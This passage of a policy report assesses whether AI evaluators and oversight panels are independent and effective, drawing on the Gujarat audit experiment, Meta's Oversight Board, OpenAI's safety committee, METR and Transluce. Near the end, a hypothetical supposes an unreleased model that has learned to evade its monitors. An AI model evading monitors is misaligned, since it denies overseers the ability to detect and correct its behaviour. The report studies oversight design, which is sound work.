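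The AI Act offers one way to combine the two. If the Commission lacks the information it needs, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The experts could come from organisations like those now working inside OpenAI, but the Commission would choose them, and a company that refused access could face a fine.

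## How can a panel's independence be assessed?

Companies have called nearly every body described so far "independent", including an Axon council led by an Axon executive. Nobody can measure independence directly, but an assessor can break it into smaller questions and answer most of them from charters, contracts and accounts.

### Eight questions

1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them? A company that picks every member can pick agreeable ones. If it can also dismiss them whenever it likes, even the others will be careful.
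2. Who pays, and can the payer stop? The important date is when the money already paid runs out.
3. Who sets the remit? A company can welcome tough questions about one product to keep the panel away from another.
4. Who controls the information? Members who can search the company's records are in a stronger position than members who have to ask for documents.
5. Who employs the staff? Part-time members rely on whoever prepares their papers.
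6. Who may publish? The answer is in the non-disclosure agreements and the rules on redaction.
7. Who can end the body, and whose consent do they need?
8. What ties do the members have? These include shares, past jobs, jobs they hope to get, and friendships.

A panel's documents show its rules, but practice can differ. DeepMind agreed to give its health panel three-year terms and then gave one-year terms. It also helps to look at what happened the last time the company and the panel disagreed. When the relevant document is secret, as OpenAI's contract with its Safety and Security Committee is, the panel's independence is unknown.

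The tests that companies and evaluators use cover only some of these questions. Anthropic's test covers shareholdings in the company and dependence on it. The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter adds that a frontier company should not own or govern its evaluators or have other significant business with them. Both tests still let the company choose its evaluators, and the best experiment on auditing suggests that this is a serious omission.

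### The Gujarat experiment

It is hard to tell from ordinary data whether being paid by a company makes an auditor more lenient, because badly run companies may choose auditors who are already lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, that avoided this problem.

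From 1996, a court required highly polluting plants there to commission a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which visited three times, measured pollutants in water and air, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The court had added sensible safeguards, requiring auditors to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, barring firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and letting the regulator strike off anyone who filed an inaccurate report.

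The system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and changed four things for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

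- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

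Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard, and suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. Such false reports were 80% less likely under the new system. Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same season, and the result held when researchers compared each firm's reports across the two. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

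When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants with the new audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off their electricity.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately, although they found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant can bribe even an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the readings. Auditors also still benefit from a reputation for leniency as long as plants choose them, however often someone checks the readings.

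### What carries over to AI

The experiment is most relevant to paid audits like those Illinois will require from 2028. Auditors in Gujarat had to be qualified, faced a limit on consecutive years and could lose their licence, but these rules did not produce honest reports while the plants hired the auditors. A state that relies on similar safeguards for AI auditors should not expect much better results.

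Two proposals would bring AI evaluation somewhat closer to the Gujarat design. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, set up with help from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A common fund would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator. But AI companies that ran a fund together could still withhold money from an evaluator they all disliked, which the plants in Gujarat could not do because they had no influence over the pool.

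Pooled payment would change little for METR and Transluce, which take no fees from the companies they assess but still need those companies to grant them access. In Gujarat, random assignment gave auditors access to plants that had not chosen them. AI assessors lack this guaranteed access more than any other part of the experiment, and it is also the hardest part to copy. The 42 audit firms working in Gujarat in the first year were roughly interchangeable, but the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members have different specialities, so a lottery might assign an expert on biological weapons to study deception.

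Checking an AI assessor's work is also harder than checking an emissions test, where two technicians can sample the same chimney and compare numbers. A second team could repeat a hacking test or recount incidents, but on questions of judgement, a second assessment can reveal a disagreement without showing who is right. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about Anthropic's warning threshold, for example, no third party could settle the matter by measurement.

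The effect on pollution depended on a regulator that could close a plant. An AI company that receives an honest but unfavorable report may face much weaker consequences.

### How honest reviewers drift

A reviewer can come to share a client's view without noticing, whereas an auditor who invents readings knows it. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others from 1997 and 2002, which suggests that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. Most reviews involve dozens of small judgements, such as whether an odd result is a warning or a glitch. A reviewer who likes and respects the engineers may give them the benefit of the doubt each time, and each decision will be defensible.

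Studies of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, are consistent with this pattern. Duflo and colleagues describe Griffin and Tang's study of a single agency. The agency's surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither study separates sincere bias from deliberate leniency, but both examined professionals with reputations to protect.

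The Gujarat auditors improved quickly once their incentives changed, so their ties to clients had not made honest work impossible. But much of their false reporting was probably deliberate, and better pay may do less to correct the bias of a reviewer who already believes he is being fair.

AI assessors can easily lose their independence, because their evidence is often ambiguous and they spend weeks or months among the people they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check.

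METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, so that conclusion is too strong. Still, these disagreements can't show how much harsher METR might have been without the friendships.

### AEF-1 and its critic

Evaluators have tried to write their own rules on independence. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations with a checklist that evaluators fill in and publish. Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the Forum is not a neutral author. METR used the checklist for a report on several companies in May 2026, and Transluce will use the standard to describe its working conditions at OpenAI.

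The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has been the Forum's most detailed critic. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He found that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. He made the map with extensive help from AI and invited readers to report errors.

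People involved in the project responded to Bak-Coleman's first essay by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard. He read it and published a second, harsher essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), on 3 December, so the Forum has had little time to answer. He describes several gaps in the standard and complains that it runs to about 19 pages and 39 references but ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in fields such as medicine.

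The checklist covers people who work for the company, or a direct competitor, while evaluating it. It doesn't ask about earlier jobs, though the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives two examples of such earlier work. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's May report, which covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of OpenAI's models. METR lists Cunningham among its technical staff, but only by name. Both men describe their work for OpenAI on their websites, so neither seems to have hidden it, but a reader of the reports would have had to know to look there.

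The checklist also has no question about job offers. According to Bak-Coleman, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No", which was literally correct. He cites METR's disclosures, so METR apparently told its readers more than the checklist required. This is still his most serious example, because an evaluator in that position could benefit from pleasing the company during the assessment.

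AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't bar that company's rivals from doing so. The evaluator only has to disclose rivals' shareholdings. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Any bias from this investment might well make Goodfire harder on OpenAI rather than more lenient, which would also be a problem.

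Disclosures can also omit donors' investments, including stakes in AI companies. METR names many of its donors, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, but it does not list its donors' investments. The auditing institute AVERI, by contrast, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its founder, Miles Brundage, described them as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, but readers should know which companies employ these donors.

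The hope of future access is the hardest tie to deal with. Transluce has not yet settled the details of its planned second assessment of OpenAI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company during the first. METR also uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Disclosing the hope of future access does little to help, since nearly every evaluator wants to return. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Only a legal right of access would remove the dependence entirely.

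Most of these gaps are easy to close. AEF-1 already contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which could cover everything on Bak-Coleman's list, but the evaluator decides what counts as relevant. If the form asked specific questions, the evaluator would have to answer each one, and a false "No" is much more embarrassing than an omission. The Forum could add questions on the last four years, current talks about jobs and donors' holdings in about a page.

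None of his examples shows that a tie changed a finding, and it is not obvious which way the ties would bias one. Donors who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe may prefer evaluators who look hard for signs of one. Their money might then influence which risks evaluators study more than it softens their reports, with loss of control getting more attention than discrimination or harm to workers.

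### Disclosure, recusal and waiting periods

A rule excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would rule out many of the people most likely to notice a hidden problem. Schuett and colleagues observe that reviewing how a company manages risk takes specific expertise that most ethics board members lack. DeepMind Health's panel had few ties to the company and no specialist in data protection, the subject of its biggest case. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's committee in September, can question its researchers on technical details partly because he used to lead some of them.

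Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest, and it lets a panel keep all its experts. Under METR's internal policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should consider whether full publication of a conflict would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". That is a good test, though METR applies it to itself. Readers must also work out for themselves how far to discount a finding because of a disclosed conflict. They can do this when they can see the evidence, but not when the company has redacted most of it.

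Recusal removes a person with a conflict of interest from the decision. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) combines recusal with rules on payment. Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates for a fair market fee, refuses any fee that depends on the result, and removes from an evaluation anyone with a financial interest in the company. The two main American cardiology associations use a milder form of recusal for their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a drug or of a competing drug may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. This approach would suit AI assessments well, because a former OpenAI engineer could tell colleagues where to look and leave the conclusions to them.

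Recusal doesn't work when the whole organisation has the tie, such as a donor, a shared office or the hope of being invited back. It is also a greater loss in a small field, as Christiano's withdrawal from the US government's model evaluations shows.

Waiting periods can apply to jobs held before a review and jobs taken after it. If an evaluator applied PNAS's 48 months as a ban, it could hire nobody who had worked at a frontier company since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, and the remaining candidates' knowledge would be badly out of date. A one-year wait seems more realistic. Banning evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after assessing it would lose less expertise, because it excludes nobody from the assessment, though it may put off some recruits. It would also have stopped the job talks at Anthropic, or at least made them pointless for a while.

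Accountants have long debated a related remedy, making companies change auditors regularly. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation when Congress tightened the rules in 2002, but Congress left it out. Rotation limits friendship between auditors and the companies they audit, but each new auditor still wants the company's business. Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though the state had rotation.

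### Four bodies rated

The table rates four bodies on the eight questions. "High" means the company has little control over the matter, "medium" means it has some control or the evidence is mixed, and "low" means it has a lot. For OpenAI's committee, "the company" includes directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards. The ratings are judgements, and a fair-minded reader could move several of them by one step.

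| Question | DeepMind Health's panel | Meta's Oversight Board | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Low: a DeepMind co-founder chose the first members, and a DeepMind executive had the final say on later ones | High: the board recruits its own members, and trustees cannot remove them over their decisions | Low: members come from a board whose directors mostly also direct the company | Low: OpenAI agreed to admit Transluce and must approve the staff it sends |
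| Money | Low: DeepMind paid year by year | Medium: Meta cannot take back what it has paid, but decides what to pay next | Medium: the company must provide reasonable resources, but has published no budget | High: Transluce accepts no payment |
| Remit | High: the panel could examine anything in the health unit | Medium: the board picks cases, but Meta must approve changes to its governing documents | Medium: broad on paper, but the contract behind it is secret | Low: OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks |
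| Information | Medium: almost everything in the unit, but not Alphabet's plans | Low: the board depends on Meta's answers | Medium: the chair can attend company board meetings, but managers may not report every warning | Medium: assessors see raw evidence, but OpenAI decides which |
| Staff | High: the panel chose its own experts | High: the trust's money pays for staff | Low: the committee has no known staff of its own | High: Transluce employs the assessors |
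| Publication | High: DeepMind had no say over the annual reports | High: the board publishes its decisions and reasons | Low: the committee does not publish its decisions | Medium: Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions |
| Ending | Low: DeepMind could close the panel with an announcement | Medium: Meta could let the money run out after 2028 | High: OpenAI needs California's consent to end the agreement that protects the committee | Low: the pilot expires, and a sequel needs OpenAI's consent |
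| Ties | High: no member had worked with the co-founder who chose them | Medium: members reportedly earn six-figure sums | Low: several members also direct the company, and one runs a large customer of it | Medium: no fee, but a strong interest in returning |

Some of the ratings are generous. OpenAI's committee gets a "high" for protection from closure, but the company only has to notify California before changing the committee's authority. Transluce gets a "high" for financial independence, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment, which could matter if the work grew.

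Transluce's "low" for appointments should be read alongside OpenAI's power to screen the assessors for conflicts of interest, which lets the company under review help judge whether its reviewers are impartial. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping people with ties to a competitor away from its secrets, but it could also use this power to reject a known critic, and the public might never find out.

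### Why the total misleads

If each "high" in the table counted for two points and each "medium" for one, Meta's board would score 10 out of 16, DeepMind Health's panel 9, Transluce's pilot 7 and OpenAI's committee 5.

Meta's board scores highest even though Meta gave it a misleading answer in the cross-check affair. Its protected terms and freedom to publish did not help, because it did not know there was anything to publish. A respected panel can even make matters worse, because people are more likely to believe a misleading answer if the panel repeats it. The score measures independence but not power. OpenAI's committee scores lowest, although it is the only one of the four that can halt a model's release.

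Adding up a panel's scores on separate criteria is a mistake, because a panel can expose a problem only if it hears about it, judges it fairly and is free to report it. A failure at any step is enough to stop it, so the chances of success at each step should be multiplied. Suppose that one panel has a 10% chance of hearing about a problem, a 90% chance of judging it fairly and a 90% chance of being able to report it. These chances average 63%, but the panel's chance of exposing the problem is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8%. A panel with a 50% chance at each step has a lower average but a 12.5% chance of exposing the problem. The numbers are invented, and real steps are not fully independent of each other, but the example shows how poor information can cancel out high scores elsewhere.

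Judging a panel only by its lowest mark would be too harsh. DeepMind could close its health panel at any time, for example, but the panel produced two useful reports before it was closed. Similarly, a six-week limit hardly matters if the question takes three weeks to answer.

A better method is to take a problem that the body should catch and follow it through the table. Suppose one of OpenAI's unreleased models has learned to evade its monitors. Transluce might find signs of this in old transcripts if OpenAI had selected the right ones. It could not publish the finding but would give it to the committee, which could stop the release without having to tell anyone why. The model might never reach customers, but outsiders would be relying entirely on a few directors, several of whom also direct the company.

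Repeating the exercise with a different problem can change which body does best. If Meta wrongly removes a politician's post, the politician knows at once and can appeal. The Oversight Board can then read the post, so its "low" rating for information matters much less.

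## How can one tell whether a panel changed what a company did?

A panel can be independent, well informed and free to publish, and still have no effect on the company. Members of Meta's Oversight Board say Meta has adopted about 75% of the board's recommendations, Axon's former ethics board took credit for changes to a licence plate reader, and the chair of OpenAI's committee testified about two delayed models. To check such claims, an outsider has to trace how the panel's advice affected the people it might have helped, and the published evidence rarely makes this possible.

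### From access to reduced harm

A successful review has six steps, and completing one doesn't guarantee the next. The panel gets access to information, finds a problem and recommends a remedy. The company then responds to the recommendation and changes its conduct, and the change reduces some harm.

The board's advice on the altered video of Joe Biden had more effect than most, because Meta accepted it and began labelling posts in May 2024. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Facebook users saw more than 360 million posts with AI labels over 29 days that October and clicked on about 6 million of them, or under 2%, to learn more. Instagram users clicked on 13 million out of 330 million, or about 4%. So Meta changed its conduct and some users noticed, but the figures don't show whether the labels made anyone less likely to believe a false video.

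For most recommendations, the only public evidence is the company's response. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, describes how the board tried to get more. In its first year, the board recorded only whether Meta said it would act. In July 2021 it set up a committee to follow up on its advice, and it hired data specialists to help. They ask Meta for implementation data, such as an internal document or a screenshot, to show whether it did what it promised, and for impact data, such as error rates, to show whether this helped. Meta often hesitates to share data because of privacy and security concerns, and sometimes it has never collected the data.

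In October 2025, Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* listed completed impact assessments for only 12 cases, though the board had made more than 300 recommendations by then. One of the 12 covers a feature that lets users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short lesson on the rules. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in three months, and more than 80% finished it. This is direct evidence that users benefited, because they would have been penalized without the feature.

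### Would the company have done it anyway?

A panel deserves credit only for the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the panel. Nobody can observe the latter, which researchers call the counterfactual.

Cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review for prominent users, illustrates the difficulty. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for weeks while they waited in the programme's queues. The Oversight Board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, reports that Meta cut the time it took to deal with 90% of these review tasks by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. The board published its opinion on cross-check in December 2022, so the timing is consistent with the board having prompted the change. But Meta had known for more than a year that the opinion was coming, and the press had exposed the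 programme even earlier. Engineers may have acted on the board's advice, or started earlier because managers could guess what it would be. They may also have been responding to the press coverage, in which case the board deserves much less credit.

Changes in what users do are even harder to attribute to a panel. Meta used to remove many posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. It relaxed this rule on the board's advice. Among posts with over 50,000 views, the board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. But people also use the word more when there is more fighting to discuss, and the comparison cannot separate that from the effect of the new rule. Shiffman and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the board cannot see the other factors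 it would need to control for.

A company can also raise its apparent rate of agreement without changing any of its plans, by consulting the panel only on easy matters where it expects to like the advice. Meta has little scope to do this with individual posts, because the board picks its own cases from users' appeals. Meta referred only eight of the 558,235 cases submitted in 2024. But Meta decides which broad policy questions to send, and it did not send the overhaul of January 2025.

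The opposite error is to overlook a panel's influence because it left no record. A manager who expects criticism may drop a plan before the panel hears of it. The panel then has no finding or recommendation to report, although it prevented the harm with less effort than any review would have taken. Axon's confidentiality rules hid similar successes by barring members from discussing products that the company abandoned.

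Some evidence can narrow these possibilities:

- A dated copy of the company's plan from before the panel saw it would show what changed afterwards.
- If rivals without a panel made the same change in the same months, the cause was probably something else, such as a new law.
- A company that first argued against a recommendation and later adopted it was probably not planning to do so anyway.
- Distinctive wording helps too. Shiffman and colleagues note that Meta's changes to its published rules often use the language of the board's recommendations.

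### What the 75% includes

The board worded the 75% claim more carefully in its annual report, which states that 74% of recommendations are "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does". The board wrote in its five-year review that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them, and Social Media Today paraphrased that claim. Yoshino and Lemos wrote in July 2026 that Meta had adopted roughly 75% "either whole or in part", which still omits that many were unfinished.

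The table gives the board's own counts for 18 August 2025. The last column shows the adoption rate if that row and all rows above it count as adopted.

| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share | Adoption rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% | 34% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% | 49% |
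| In progress | 89 | 28% | 77% |
| Declined after Meta studied whether it was feasible | 12 | 4% | |
| Declined | 34 | 11% | |
| Ignored, or changed into something else | 26 | 8% | |

The loosest definition gives 77%, slightly more than the board's headline figure, and the board does not explain the gap. Requiring proof of full implementation lowers the figure to 19%. The most useful single figure is probably 34%, because it covers changes that Meta has at least partly made and that the board could confirm.

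Even 34% may be unfair to Meta, because some of the 89 recommendations in progress require engineering work that takes years. Excluding all 89, Meta had provably carried out 47% of recommendations at least in part, up from 41% in December 2023. But the number of recommendations that Meta ignored or changed into something else had also risen since the previous annual report, from 16 to 26, the largest proportional increase of any category.

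The 47 recommendations without published proof are the hardest to interpret. Meta may have carried out some of them without documenting the changes, but others cover work that Meta says it was already doing. If that is true, those recommendations changed nothing, and counting them as adopted credits the panel with decisions the company had already made.

Meta's own measure is looser still. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations. A recommendation can therefore count towards the 80% before Meta has decided whether to follow it.

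Some recommendations stay undecided for a long time. Meta's Oversight Board made 17 recommendations about the company's January 2025 policy overhaul, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). One asked Meta to work out how the new rules might harm LGBT people and to report on this every six months. Meta was also asked to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hateful conduct policy, which is not technically difficult. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* (2026), a public list updated in August 2026, still showed the company assessing the feasibility of both requests more than a year after it had replied to them.

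The same list contains 24 recommendations that Meta answered between January and early August 2026. Meta promised to implement four fully and 11 in part, was assessing three, said it already did four and refused two. It had fully completed only one, though most of the others were too recent for this to mean much. That one asked Meta to give users a chance to correct a hateful post themselves. The board wanted something comparable to a warning that Meta had introduced on its earlier advice, and added "if this intervention is no longer in effect", so it apparently didn't know whether Meta had kept the warning. The warning had worked, since users who saw such a notice deleted their posts more than 20% of the time, according to Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*. A company can undo a change without announcing it, even after the change has been counted as a success.

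Meta also marks a recommendation "complete" when it has done what it promised in its reply, which may be less than the board asked for. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, the board asked it to give researchers quick access to the replacement. The board would count this as done when Meta supplied a list of former users and showed that at least 75% got access within three weeks. Meta built a new application page, declined to share the list because of its privacy rules, and marked the recommendation complete. The board also wanted a survey showing that at least 75% of users could reasonably continue their research. Meta marked that complete too. It cited its contacts with users and a public log of improvements to the tool but gave no survey results.

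### Why importance can reverse the picture

An adoption rate counts a correction to a help page the same as a change to the whole moderation system. Suppose a panel makes ten recommendations, eight minor ones worth one point each and two major ones worth ten points each, for a total of 28 points. The table compares two invented companies.

| Company | Adopts | Adoption rate | Rate weighted by importance |
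|---|---|---|---|
| A | All eight minor recommendations | 80% | 8 out of 28, or 29% |
| B | Both major recommendations | 20% | 20 out of 28, or 71% |

Company A looks four times as responsive by the simple count, but company B has done more than twice as much of what matters.

Meta's record is somewhat closer to company A's. Shiffman and colleagues sorted the recommendations by type in December 2023. Changes to the wording of Meta's published rules made up 51% of the recommendations with proof of full or partial implementation, but only 28% of those in progress. Changes to how Meta enforces its rules made up 29% and 47%, respectively. Enforcement changes take longer to build and often affect nearly all users. They are also harder to prove, because anyone can read a new rule but only Meta can see its internal systems. Some of the difference therefore reflects what the board can check rather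 than what Meta is willing to do.

Weighting recommendations by importance is open to abuse, because a panel could decide afterwards that the advice the company took was the important part. The panel should rank each recommendation when it makes it, before it knows how the company will respond. A panel can also raise its score by asking for less. The law article *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* accuses the board of avoiding the hardest questions and of failing to provide meaningful measures of its impact. The board's request that Meta study the harm from its new rules was not timid, but the complaint about measures is still reasonable because Meta has assessed the impact in so few cases.

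### What can a veto's record show?

Even when a panel can block decisions, counting how often it does so may not show whether it is strong. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested two delays, which is consistent with either a strong or a weak committee.

Suppose two committees each review 20 models and delay two unsafe ones. The first oversees a careful company that submitted three unsafe models, so it missed one. The second oversees a careless company that submitted 12, so it missed ten. Both can truthfully report two delays in 20 reviews. Telling them apart requires knowing how many unsafe models each company submitted, which a list of delays doesn't include.

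Few refusals by OpenAI's committee would be a good sign if engineers regularly added safeguards before a review because they expected the committee to ask for them, but a bad sign if serious problems kept appearing in models it had approved. Early and final drafts of the safety documents could show whether engineers did this. The lack of pushback that the chair described could mean that managers respect the committee or that the delays cost them little. It would therefore help to know whether either delay was expensive, for example because a rival was about to launch a similar model.

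The record should also include the committee's requests for more data, because a count of formal delays leaves out the time these requests added. But a request can be a serious challenge or a routine question, and outsiders would need to see what the company did in response.

### An undercover test

One way to test a review body is to send it a bad plan and see whether the plan is approved. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested research-ethics boards this way. These boards must approve clinical trials of experimental drugs and medical devices before the trials can begin. Most boards were historically part of universities, but companies can also pay a commercial board to review their trials. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes the operation, which ran from January 2008 to March 2009.

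The investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a company whose only premises were a mailbox. They gave the device features that the US drug regulator lists as examples of significant risk, and left parts of the study plan vague. They then sent the plan to three commercial boards.

Two of the boards asked questions too thorough for the investigators to answer. One wanted the results of animal tests that the plan mentioned but that had never taken place. A member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board asked for minor edits, judged the study "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously. The investigators had falsely told this board that the regulator had already cleared the device, and the board did not check the regulator's public database. ProPublica's *Reports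 Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the third board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company.

The investigators also set up a fake ethics board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans for a new site in a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The US health department registered the fake board without checking that it existed. It then accepted the board as the reviewer for the investigators' fake device company. The company could have used this approval to apply for federal research money.

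The test was small, and the GAO had chosen boards with light paperwork, so one approval out of three does not show how often such boards fail. Its strength is that the investigators knew the right answer in advance, so they could tell that the third board was wrong even though its files would have shown a review, requests for edits and a unanimous vote. A count of refusals might also have missed one of the better boards, because the investigators gave up when they could not answer its questions. Fourteen years later, the title of GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) still included a call for action to "examine effectiveness".

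A regulator, or a director acting with the panel's general consent, could test an AI company's panel by slipping a safety case with a known flaw, such as a missing test result, into its papers. The organiser would reveal the flaw before anyone relied on the panel's answer. An invented company wouldn't fool the panel, because it serves one company and knows its staff. An even simpler test would suit OpenAI's committee, which may never have heard about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. Someone could file a harmless mock incident report with a safety team and time how long it took to reach the committee. One could learn from such tests what a panel gets to see and what it finds, but little about whether the company would act on its findings.

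### The Stanford evaluation

Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes the university's Ethics and Society Review, which examines AI research before it starts. Researchers who want funding from the university's AI institute must describe how their project might harm society and what they would do about it. A panel of academics from several fields reads the statement and, if it has concerns, works with the researchers on a better plan. The institute releases the money only when the process is complete. Like OpenAI's committee, the panel steps in before the work goes ahead.

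The people who built the review also evaluated its first year, working with the institute that gives out the grants. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports the study, which surveyed and interviewed the researchers. According to Stanford CASBS's *Ethics and Society Review*, all the researchers who responded were willing to submit future projects, and 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project. Because so few people responded, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. According to The Stanford Daily, the panel had asked the researchers behind 16 grants to revise their plans, and 67% of that group reported an influence on the design.

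This evidence goes further than a company's promise to act, because the researchers said they had changed their projects. But these are their own accounts, and they may have wanted to please an institute that funds them. The study had no comparison group of researchers who skipped the review, some of whom might also have changed their plans. All the participants were willing to go through the review again, but that could mean either that it helped them or that it was no burden. The study did not test whether the changed projects did less harm, which might take years to learn. By 2025 the team had run the review for five years, and *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*, by Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, recommended that the main US science funder build similar reflection into its grants.

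An AI panel could easily copy the survey by having engineers report anonymously what they changed because of a review. The written statements are more valuable because, if a company had to file its plan before the panel saw it, anyone with access could compare the first version with the last instead of relying on memory.

A stronger design would use random selection, as the Gujarat audit experiment did. A company with hundreds of small product changes a year could send a random half to its panel and later compare complaints or errors in the two groups. Teams that might face a review could become more careful even if the panel never looked at their work, so the comparison would probably understate the panel's effect. The method wouldn't work for frontier models, because a company releases only a handful each year and no responsible company would leave a dangerous one unreviewed for an experiment.

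### Records that a panel could publish

Most of what outsiders lack is ordinary paperwork. A panel could publish the records in the table once or twice a year.

| Record | What to include | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Each document, interview or test the panel asked for, with dates, and whether the company agreed, delayed or refused | Whether the panel could see enough to find problems |
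| Plans | A summary of the company's plan before the review, and of the final version | What changed during the review |
| Advice | The date, one action per recommendation, its importance, and a test for when it is complete | Whether the panel asked for anything difficult |
| Replies | The company's answer in its own words, with a deadline | Whether the company accepted the advice or changed its meaning |
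| Later checks | What the panel confirmed after six months and again after two years, and what it could not confirm | Whether the change happened and lasted |
| Dissent | The votes, and the reasons of members who disagreed | Whether the panel argued about hard cases |
| Gaps | Major decisions that the company took without asking, and incidents that the panel learned of from the press | Whether the company consults the panel only on easy matters |

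The rule of one action per recommendation comes from the Oversight Board's experience. In 2021 the board asked Meta to publish a report on how it had enforced all its rules during the Covid pandemic, but Meta replied about its efforts against Covid misinformation. Shiffman and colleagues blame the misunderstanding partly on the board, which put several requests into one recommendation and didn't say what would count as success. The board now includes a test of success with its recommendations and gives Meta a chance to ask what the board means. Its public tracker, described in *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*, already covers the board's recommendations, Meta's replies and later checks.

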